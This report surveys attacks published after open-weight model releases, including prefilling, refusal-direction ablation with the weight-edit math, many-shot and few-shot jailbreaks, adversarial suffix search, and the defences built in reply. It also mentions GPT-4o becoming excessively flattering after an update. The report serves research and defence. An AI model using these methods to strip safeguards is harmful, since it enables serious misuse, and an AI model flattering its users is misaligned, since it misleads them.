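# Attack techniques invented after an open-weight model is released

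## What can still change after a model's weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most well-known ones are language models, programs that continue a piece of text, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI have all published some. Before publication, a developer usually trains the model to decline requests for help with serious harm, and may test how well that training holds up. Researchers keep looking for ways to break this training after release, so attacks developed years later can be used on models whose protections date from the day of release. It is an open question how much a developer can learn before release about attacks that nobody has invented yet.

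### Weights, activations and refusals

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that turn input text into output text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, the larger of which has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gigabytes and runs on a single data-centre chip. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 240 years on one chip, while copying it takes as long as a large download.

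The weights stay the same from one request to the next, but the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output, change. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In gpt-oss-120b, each token becomes a list of 2,880 numbers, 36 layers update that list in turn, and the model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the reply and runs the model again. Each step therefore computes P(next token | request, reply so far), which means the probabilities depend on the tokens already in the reply as well as on the request.

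A model gets its knowledge, both useful and harmful, from pretraining on trillions of tokens. Refusal training comes later and makes the model less likely to produce harmful knowledge, but leaves that knowledge in place. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and the developer trains the model on the ratings. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data so that the model would not learn it.

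Both kinds of safeguard are stored in the model's weights, and refusal seems to be a rather shallow change to them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, which more fine-tuning can remove.

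### Copies that nobody can update

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer change the copies that other people hold. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that it would have no way to add mitigations or revoke access.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the release of gpt-oss-120b with an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. After the April 2025 update, outsiders found GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

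After a model's weights are published, sites like Hugging Face can still take the model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this creates a real barrier for casual misusers but does not stop a motivated person from finding a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but this works only if downstream users choose to install it (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*), and someone who wants the old flaw has a reason not to.

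The operator of a hosted model keeps the weights and handles every request. When a new attack appears, the operator can filter the model's inputs or outputs, replace the model with a retrained version for all users at once, or close the attacker's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupted a series of malicious operations on its hosted models over eight months and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

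Hosted models are also vulnerable to attack. The *Second Key Update* collects developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025, which show that attackers given ten tries could get malicious instructions past the safeguards about half the time. Some operators also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override its guardrails. But after a successful attack, the operator of a hosted model can use what it learns to fix that model, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can apply the lesson to its next model but can't change the copies already downloaded.

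Developers sometimes publish filters alongside open weights. These help a well-meaning business, but they offer no protection against the person running the model, who can leave them switched off.

### Four points of access

Someone who holds the weights can intervene at the prompt, at the output, in the activations or in the weights themselves.

The prompt is the only point of attack that is also open to users of hosted models. A prompt attack changes only the text given to the model, for instance by wrapping a request in role-play, adding a string of characters found by automated search, or filling a long prompt with examples of compliance, which is called many-shot prompting. These attacks are easier for someone who holds the weights, because no filter screens the prompt, nobody counts the attempts, and the attacker can use the weights to calculate which changes to the text would make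 a refusal less likely. A prompt can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no training on biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a text containing the answer.

The holder of the weights can write the beginning of the model's output, which is called a prefill attack. This opening is usually an agreement to help, which makes a refusal improbable. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) explains that safety training often raises the probability of refusing immediately after a harmful request, and the imposed opening skips that point. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending models against tampering, adds that a prefill attack edits no weights and estimates no internal direction. It is not quite a prompt attack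 either, because the attacker's text is in the model's reply. The holder also controls how randomly the software picks among the probable tokens, and can generate hundreds of replies and keep the one that best suits their purpose.

Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can read and change its activations, the numbers it computes while running. Hosted services do not normally expose these. An attacker can add or remove a pattern in the activations at some layer as the model runs. Refusal-direction ablation, for example, removes a direction that largely controls whether the model refuses. The attacker can also write this edit permanently into the weights.

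Finally, anyone who has the weights can change them, most often by fine-tuning. Pruning (deleting some weights), merging two models and storing the weights at lower precision can also weaken safeguards. Researchers call changes to activations or weights tampering attacks. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make this laborious.

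These interventions demand very different amounts of skill and equipment, but the difficulty of the harder ones offers limited protection. One capable team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for people with no expertise to download. Thousands of the open-weight text models already available were fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

### What an attack success rate measures

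Researchers usually measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model fulfils, as judged by a stated grader (often another language model). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much two details underlying this definition can change the rate.

One thing that can still change is the number of attempts an attacker makes. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and 392 attempts, the limit set in one published method, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 plain requests fifty times, with fairly random sampling, to a small version of Llama 2, which Meta had released in 2023. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An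 earlier study that used the same requests but a different grader had reported 31% for single tries. Repeated attempts alone may account for much of the apparent success of some elaborate attacks.

The grader can also skew comparisons between models. Suppose two models each comply with half of all requests, and the grader judges 80% of each model's responses correctly. If its errors overstate compliance for one model and understate it for the other, the measured rates could be 60% and 46%, and the second model would look safer even though the true rates are equal.

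Struppek and colleagues tested prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, on 50 open-weight models. They tried 23 ways of writing the opening, in five versions each, and used the lower of two graders' scores for their main figures. On most of the large recent models, the best single way succeeded for between 74% and somewhat over 90% of 179 harmful requests. When a success by any of the 23 counted, the rate was close to 100% for nearly all of those models and 75% for the most resistant. The study has a good control, in which the models received each request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests without a prefill, so prefilling could raise its rate much less than it could for models that had resisted the requests.

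Comparing an attack success rate published in 2023 with one published in 2026 can show that attacks have improved only if both tests used the same number of attempts, the same grader and the same requests.

### Three senses of "new"

Whether an attack is new depends on when the model came out and which attacks its developer tried before release. An attack class is a family of attacks that share a mechanism, such as editing activations or retraining the weights. An attack variant is a version within a known class that is stronger, needs fewer resources or differs in some other way.

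An attack can be new because nobody had described its class when the model was released. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, but researchers did not publish refusal-direction ablation, a method for removing a model's refusals, until 2024. Meta's testers therefore had no published version of this attack to run.

A new attack can also be a variant of a known one. Vega and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and in February 2026 Struppek and colleagues published 23 prefill strategies, most of them previously unpublished, along with prefills tailored to particular models. A tester in 2025 could have known about prefill attacks without having these new versions.

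The attack may also be an old one that the developer did not test. Research on removing safeguards by fine-tuning, for example, dates from 2023 or earlier. Yet when Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025, only the gpt-oss documentation reported any tampering tests. They caution that developers may have run tests without documenting them. Still, if someone later breaks one of the other nine families by ordinary fine-tuning, the result will add to what is known about the model rather than about the attack.

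The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Ordinary diligence would catch a known attack that the developer hadn't tested. Harder and more varied tests within a known class might catch a new variant, or at least show how much margin a safeguard has. If nobody has described a class of attack, developers have no test for it to make harder. The category an attack belongs to can also depend on the model. Prefilling was an undescribed class, or close to it, for models released before the 2023 work, but it was familiar by the time gpt-oss was released.

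### Two kinds of harm

A later attack on an older model can do harm in two quite separate ways.

If the person who holds the weights misuses them, all four points of access are open, and the developer can neither see the misuse nor intervene. How bad this is depends on what the model can do without its safeguards, and on whether newer models or other tools offer the same help. Removing refusals does not create a dangerous ability that the model lacked. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, and the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry and in cyber operations. That result shows what OpenAI's own methods could elicit from the model in 2025, and better methods could elicit more.

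In the other case, an outsider attacks a product that still runs the older model, such as a shop's customer-service assistant. The attacker can normally control only the prompt or a document that the product will read, and the business running the product may be the victim. Many products could be exposed in this way. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, reports that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter that August were Chinese open-weight models, and products built on such a model inherit its flaws. Access to the weights can also make it easier to break the safeguards of unmodified copies, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warned. An attacker can test prompts on a private copy, unobserved and for as long as it takes, and then send the finished prompt to the product.

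The business can respond, however, because it controls the system around the model, as the operator of a hosted model does. It can add filters, which OpenAI tells companies using gpt-oss they will need in some contexts, or it can move to a newer model. It will do so only if it hears of the attack and is willing to pay for the change. It may also have unknowingly weakened the model's refusals, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can do this. A more robust successor model protects the product once the business switches to it, but does not affect copies of the old model that misusers already have.

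## How did refusal-direction ablation defeat models already published?

Eleven months after Meta released Llama 2, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) described a way to make the model stop refusing harmful requests without further training. The method, refusal-direction ablation (popularly "abliteration"), worked on all 13 chat models tested, all of which were already public. Unlike fine-tuning on harmful examples, ablation needs only a few hundred requests and no harmful example answers. The computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters was under $5.

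### Finding and removing the direction

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer computes another list of the same length and adds it to the first. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, an early layer's contribution stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it out.

One can also think of the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. Many concepts seem to have their own direction, and the arrow extends further along it when the concept is present. Interpretability researchers had steered models with such directions before anyone used one to remove refusals.

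To find the direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then averaged the activations within each set. Averaging cancels most of the differences in topic, length and wording between individual requests. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one therefore leaves mainly what the harmful requests have in common, including the model's tendency to refuse them. The researchers did this for each layer and token position, kept the candidate direction whose removal reduced refusals most, and scaled it to length 1 to get the refusal direction r.

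For any activation x, the dot product r·x (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) measures how far x extends along r. Ablation subtracts exactly that much of r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Suppose the stream had only two numbers, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 2). Then r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, and 4.6 times r is (2.76, 3.68). Subtracting this from x gives x' = (2.24, −1.68), which has no component along r, since 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0. Its component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 2.8. In a real model, ablation removes one dimension out of thousands and leaves the others unchanged, which helps explain why the model can still write, reason and answer questions.

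The researchers made this change at all layers and for all tokens, then gave the models 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models had refused nearly all of them, and the ablated models refused far fewer. Adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Together, these results show that r controls refusal and doesn't just distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

An attacker can also build the change into the weights. Each contribution to the stream is a weight matrix W multiplied by some of the layer's internal activations h. Replacing W with W' = W − r(rᵀW), where rᵀ is r written as a row, changes the contribution from Wh to Wh − r(r·Wh), which is the same projection as before. Projecting each contribution separately gives the same total as projecting their sum. In the toy case, suppose a second layer contributes (1, 3), which projects to (−0.8, 0.6). The two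 projected contributions add up to (1.44, −1.08), which is also the projection of the original total, (6, 5). If the attacker edits every matrix that feeds the stream, the stream never has a component along r, whatever the prompt. The result is an ordinary model file that runs in the same software at the same speed, and people who download it don't need to know anything about activations.

### Thirteen models and a system prompt

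The 13 models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. To compare ablation with other attacks, Arditi and colleagues used HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own grader. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt, which is the text an operator puts ahead of the user's messages. The choice made an enormous difference for one family of models and very little for another:

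| Ablated model | Success with default system prompt | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (Meta) | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 7B (Alibaba) | 79.2% | 74.8% |

The researchers attribute the difference to the models' default system prompts. Llama-2's explicitly told the model to avoid harmful and unethical content, while Qwen's was minimal. This explanation is plausible because ablation removes a model's trained habit of refusing but leaves its ability to follow instructions, including an instruction to avoid harmful content.

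The system prompt offers little protection, though, because anyone who can edit a model's weights can run it on their own machine and leave the prompt empty. The 79.9% success rate without a system prompt is therefore the better measure of how well Llama-2's safeguards withstood the attack. Testing by the benchmark's rules would have understated the attack's success by a factor of about 3.5.

The edited models also kept most of their knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, changed by less than two points in the main comparison.

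### One direction or several?

Later researchers have disputed the claim in the paper's title, that a single direction mediates refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews the evidence on both sides. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages, and found multi-dimensional cones of them. Piras and colleagues (2026) reported that removing several directions works better than removing one. Other researchers found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, which suggests that the difference between the averages mixes two signals.

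Joad and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering a model along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to *INSEP*, the directions therefore affect how a model refuses more than whether it refuses. In Llama-3-8B, one dominant direction controlled refusal, while smaller ones, such as one for role-play, modified it.

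*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also suggests, from experiments on Google's Gemma-2-9B, that parts of the refusal direction encode the form of a refusal. The unmodified model answered every harmful test request with a formal refusal. After the researchers removed one part of the direction at a late layer, 75% of its answers were still formal refusals, 15% steered away from the request without openly declining, and 10% did neither. A grader that looked only for phrases like "I cannot" might count both of the last two groups, 25% of the answers, as successful attacks.

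I think most of these researchers would agree that ablating one direction is enough to disable most refusals in many models, but that refusal may also depend on other mechanisms in the network.

 For a defender the difference is important, because a safeguard built around one direction may fail against an attacker who removes several.

### Newer methods and newer models

Many variants since 2024 keep the basic idea but refine the edit. Some disturb harmless activations less, and others remove several directions at once. A recent variant, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), does not use directions. It adjusts chosen weight matrices so that their outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, while leaving the harmless outputs unchanged. ARA could therefore work even if refusal has no single direction.

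ARA's developer reports that the older methods work well on older models but often fail on the latest ones. Young tested whether newer models are harder to attack this way, using five pairs of older and newer releases, such as Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Each method got the same search budget, and Young counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused. With direction-based methods, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher. With ARA, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

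These results don't show a general trend towards resistance. Only one pair, from the OLMo family, showed an increase in resistance that clearly exceeded the variation between runs, and only against direction-based methods. In the Gemma pair, the increase against these methods came from a set of requests for malicious code, and it reversed on the public test sets. The ARA figures also come from a single run per model, and an attacker with more time could search for longer than Young did.

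When a newer model does resist ablation, the cause may be its design rather than better safety training. Some architectures rescale a layer's output after the edited matrix, which lets part of the removed direction back into the residual stream. Later layers can also partly compensate for an edit. A developer who saw a low success rate before release could easily mistake these effects for a strong safeguard, and a variant of the attack suited to the architecture might then overcome them.

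Ablation can damage other abilities, especially mathematics. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested four tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and measured the effect on ability for a smaller group. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the change ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, to a loss of 18.8. The largest loss was in Yi-1.5-9B, whose score fell from 70.9% to 52.1% after it was modified with Heretic, a tool that automatically searches for an effective edit. A simpler tool left the same model at 72.4%, and Heretic barely changed the score of Mistral-7B.

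The loss in mathematical ability therefore depends on the tool and the model, and an attacker can try several combinations. But the comparison between tools reports the number of remaining refusals only for Heretic, so the simpler tools may have preserved more ability partly because they removed fewer refusals. Each result also comes from a single run.

Counting refusals was difficult too. Measured by key-phrase matching, Heretic's success rate ranged from 46% to 98% across eight models. Young then checked 900 responses with a trained classifier, which counted 95.7% as non-refusals, compared with 72.2% under key-phrase matching. Many responses contained a warning but still answered the request.

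A model that answers a harmful request in full may still answer it poorly. In an experiment cited in Young's 2026 study, removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### From a paper to thousands of modified models

In June 2024, the same month Arditi and colleagues posted their paper, Maxime Labonne published a Hugging Face tutorial that popularised the permanent weight edit. Automated tools followed, including Heretic, which appeared in 2025 and searches for an edit that removes refusals while changing the model's answers to harmless requests as little as possible. It worked on all 16 models in Young's 2025 comparison, including one with a quite different architecture. Young gives times for eight of the models, and each took between 33 and 109 minutes. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026)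 note in *Decoy Direction Optimization* that such tools run on a consumer graphics card and require no machine-learning expertise.

A 2025 audit by Sokhansanj, which Muhamed and colleagues cite, provides the best available count of downloadable modified models. It found more than 8,600 safety-modified models across 1,300 account names in public repositories. More than half were in a format suited to home computers, and recorded downloads totaled tens of millions.

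The audit counted models modified by any method, including fine-tuning, so ablation accounts for only some of them. Download counts also don't measure how many people used the models or what they used them for.

### Defences built in reply

Researchers soon designed defences against ablation. In 2024 Yu and colleagues trained models to keep refusing when the refusal direction was removed, which reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Later defences change how the model refuses or make the direction harder to find.

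Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that ablation works so well because refusals are short and formulaic, which concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They fine-tuned three small models to give longer refusals containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a reason. After ablation, the ordinary Llama-2-7B refused 21% of harmful requests, while the fine-tuned version refused 93%. The other two models, both from the Qwen family, refused about 15% without the fine-tuning and above 90% with it.

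The defence lowered MMLU scores by about one point before any attack. The researchers recomputed the refusal directions on the defended models and chose the one that removed the most refusals while leaving the output reasonably coherent, so the attack did not use an outdated direction. But they did not test an attack designed to defeat extended refusals, such as one that removes several directions.

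Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, instead tries to disguise the signal. The method edits the matrices that contribute the refusal signal to the stream so that they produce small random patterns, or aliases, in its place. It then adjusts later matrices to respond to the aliases much as they had to the original signal. On Truong's refusal score, which is not a percentage, ablation reduced Llama-3-8B from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defence, and to 7.8 with it. Gemma-2-9B scored −16.0 after ablation without the defence and −1.3 with it, but the defence also cut the model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 34%.

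Truong tested only one attack and did not test an attacker who knew about the aliases and searched for them. An independent evaluation in *INSEP* was less favourable. On Qwen2.5-7B, the aliases kept harmful compliance very low, but only about half of the model's responses were coherent, and a grader that checks only for harmful answers can count incoherent responses as safe.

Decoy Direction Optimization, which Muhamed and colleagues published in September 2026, leaves the refusal mechanism in place but distorts the attacker's measurement of the refusal direction. It repurposes a few neurons that normally have little effect. When a request is harmful, these neurons add a large signal to the residual stream, perpendicular to the refusal direction. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests then points mostly towards this decoy, so an attacker who removes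 it leaves most of the refusal mechanism intact.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the true direction such an attacker can find. In the simplest case, the overlap between the attacker's direction and the true one is at most the size of the refusal part of the measured difference divided by the size of the whole difference. If the refusal part has size 4 and the whole has size 20, the overlap is at most 0.2, where 1 is an exact match. The decoys have to be chosen carefully. On Llama-3-8B, standard ablation had a success rate of 85.1% without decoys, 72.3% with random decoys and 1.8% with optimised ones.

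The optimised defence also kept the average attack success rate below 10% in each of six model families, and reduced Heretic's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a data-centre chip.

Unlike the tests of extended refusals and aliases, this study included an attacker who knew about the defence. The attacker removed a direction, measured again, removed the next one and continued for up to eight rounds. This raised the success rate from 1.8% with the standard method to 65% in the worst case, so much of the protection depended on the attacker using the standard method. The comparable figure for the best of the defences that retrain the model was 58%. The attacker could not fine-tune the model and had no copy of the original weights, so 65% is not an upper limit.

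The defender also has to guess how many directions a future attacker will remove. Spreading the decoy signal over more directions helps against attackers who remove many, but it makes each decoy weaker. When Muhamed and colleagues increased the number of decoy groups from one to four, the success rate of an attack that removed a single direction rose from 10% to 27%.

*INSEP* (November 2026) trains a model so that its activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction an attacker would estimate. Training reduces their separation, measured as the squared distance between the two averages divided by the sum of the two variances, and rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and helpful answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the defence lowered the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.80 to 0.05 after standard ablation and from 0.85 to 0.17 after Heretic.

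The same evaluation covered six earlier defences and eight models, and it shows that results can carry over poorly from one model to another. When Muhamed and colleagues tested the 2024 defence by Yu and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, standard ablation succeeded only 4.4% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, *INSEP* found that the same defence hardly reduced harm from standard ablation, which was 0.73 with the defence and 0.80 without it. Differences in how each team trained the defence may explain part of this.

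*INSEP* did not test an attacker who optimised a new direction against the defended model. It did run a small test of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, in which all seven defences left the harm score within 0.07 of the undefended model's. Defences against ablation can therefore offer little protection against an attacker who uses another method.

These defences protect only the copies that contain them. Truong warns that a developer must apply the aliases before the first release, because an attacker who has the original weights can ablate those instead. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could add decoys to models before redistributing them, but this would protect only the new copies. Researchers have tested three of these defences on Llama-3-8B, but the version that Meta released in 2024 has none of them.

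## What did later prompting methods do to older models?

Refusal-direction ablation edits a model's weights or activations, but other attacks published since Llama 2's release change only the text the model is given. Some of them work on both private copies and products that run an old model.

### Many-shot prompting

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If the prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model will usually give its French translation. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

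Many-shot prompting uses this ability to overcome refusal training. The attacker writes an imaginary conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the real question at the end. Researchers tried this with a handful of examples in 2023. A year later, Anil, Durmus and colleagues used hundreds in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. This was possible because developers had lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. During 2023 the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million.

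The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two open-weight models, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Their most detailed results are for Claude 2.0, where the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256 on several tasks. On requests that broke developers' usage policies, the share of harmful answers rose as follows:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
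|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Prompts containing 128 examples succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0 on HarmBench, the collection of requests also used to test ablation. The best earlier attack on that model in the benchmark's own results succeeded 2% of the time.

The method also worked when the examples came from several kinds of harm other than the one the attacker was asking about, but not when they came from only one other kind. An attacker can therefore use the method to ask for dangerous knowledge they don't have.

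### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues found that the attack's strength followed a power law. If n is the number of examples, then on average

−log P(harmful answer | n examples) = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative log-likelihood, which is zero when the harmful answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly extra examples make it more likely, and K is the lower limit of the negative log-likelihood. When K is zero, the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with steepness α.

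To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose C is 8, α is 1/2 and K is zero. The negative log-likelihood is then 8 divided by the square root of n. With 4 examples it is 4, so the probability of the harmful answer is e^(−4), or about 2%. The probability rises to about 14% with 16 examples and 61% with 256.

Further safety training of Claude models raised C but left α almost unchanged, as did training on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples. In the invented case, if extra training doubles C to 16, the probability at 16 examples falls from 14% to 2%, but it still rises to 61% at 1,024 examples. The attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability, which matters only if the context window is too short to hold them.

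Anil and colleagues saw similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia questions. This suggests that the attack relies on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, so a developer may struggle to block the attack without damaging that ability. Larger models also tended to learn faster from examples, so they needed fewer before they gave harmful answers.

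### Llama 2's short window

Llama 2's context window holds 4,096 tokens. If each example in the hypothetical case takes 250 tokens, at most 16 fit, and the attack can't get past 14%. Reaching 61% would take 256 examples, or 64,000 tokens.

The real prompts were about as long. Those for policy-breaking requests used nearly 70,000 tokens for 200 or more examples. At roughly 300 tokens per example, Llama 2's context window would hold about 13. With 16 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to no more than 6% of requests in any category. Llama 2 might have behaved differently, but the comparison suggests roughly how much its window limited the attack.

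Attacks that used short examples still worked within this limit. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models, including Llama 2, give the undesirable answers to yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits. The context window therefore protected more against requests for long, detailed instructions, which are probably more useful to a criminal.

People who hold the weights can also try to lengthen the context window, usually by changing how the model represents token positions. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites several such methods, one of which extends windows beyond two million tokens. There seems to be no published test of many-shot prompting on a Llama 2 with an extended window, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from newer models with long windows.

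Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The attack's success first peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler text could work. The researchers concluded that the length of the prompt mattered more than its content.

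Their result qualifies the power law but does not refute it. Most of their prompts began with an instruction to misbehave. When the instruction was safe, the main effect was the rise near maximum length. They also measured success rates on 50 requests, while the power law describes log-probabilities. Log-probabilities can improve steadily while the success rate stays near zero.

In one comparison, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones on Llama 3.1 8B before it was trained to follow instructions. After that training, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, but that training may not have covered long prompts with innocent content.

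Other studies also found that longer prompts can weaken refusals, but not in every model. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that surrounding a harmful request with long, entirely harmless text is enough to weaken refusals, and *LongSafety* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the prompts of AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens, and some models refused more often and others less often.

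Changes that users make for convenience can have similar effects. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) finds that adding a component to condense long inputs can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody is attacking it.

Llama 2 with an extended context window would probably refuse less reliably in long prompts, because its safety training can't have included prompts longer than 4,096 tokens. But a crude extension could make the model worse at learning from the examples in the prompt, which would weaken the attack.

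### Fitting the attack into the old window

In June 2024, *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues) described a version of the attack that needs only a few examples, so attackers did not need a longer context window. Plain few-example prompts had a success rate near zero on Llama-2-7B. The researchers made the examples imitate the formatting that separates turns in the model's own conversations, and used an automated search to find the combination of examples most likely to make the model start complying.

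The new version succeeded on more than 80% of 50 harmful requests in every test against Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and on more than 95% in most tests. Neither change alone was enough on these models. The researchers used the correct system prompts, so unlike the strongest ablation result, this one does not depend on removing Llama 2's instruction to avoid harmful content.

Llama 2's short context window therefore limited one version of the attack for less than a year after the model's release. A developer who had tested only plain few-example prompts would have seen an attack success rate near zero and could have mistaken that for robustness.

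Llama 2 still resisted some prompts. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested eight models against a set of known jailbreak prompts. Llama-2-7B gave safe answers 86.5% of the time, the highest rate of the eight, compared with 75.6% for the newer Qwen3-8B and 35.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts that worked best against Llama 2 came from searches tuned to the model itself, which its open weights make possible.

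### Searching for a suffix

The best-known search of this kind dates from July 2023, the month Meta released Llama 2. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. They choose a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to agree usually continues.

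The search minimises

L = −log P(agreeing opening | request, suffix)

Because trying every possible suffix would take far too long, the software uses the model's weights to calculate a gradient, which estimates how L would change if a different token stood at each position. It picks promising replacements, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one that lowers L most, and repeats.

To make a suffix that works for many requests, the researchers optimised it on 25 at once. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 others not used in the search. AutoPrompt, a similar method from 2020, reached 35% on the unseen requests. The main difference, which seems small, is that AutoPrompt looks for replacements at one position per step, while the newer method looks at all positions.

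The 84% depends partly on how the researchers counted successes. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which says it follows their scoring, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal". As with ablation, this phrase matching can miscount, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Suffixes can also work on models they weren't optimised on. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two families of open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on hosted models. They counted an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked. By that measure, the success rate was 87% for GPT-3.5, 66% for Google's PaLM 2, 47% for GPT-4 and 2% for Claude 2. The researchers suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

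These suffixes mostly look like gibberish, so a filter that flags improbable text can catch them. Zheng and colleagues' few-example prompts read more like ordinary language, and they succeeded more than 95% of the time in most of their tests with added defences, including such filters. Researchers, and more recently AI agents, have also written stronger algorithms for finding suffixes.

### Writing the first words of the answer

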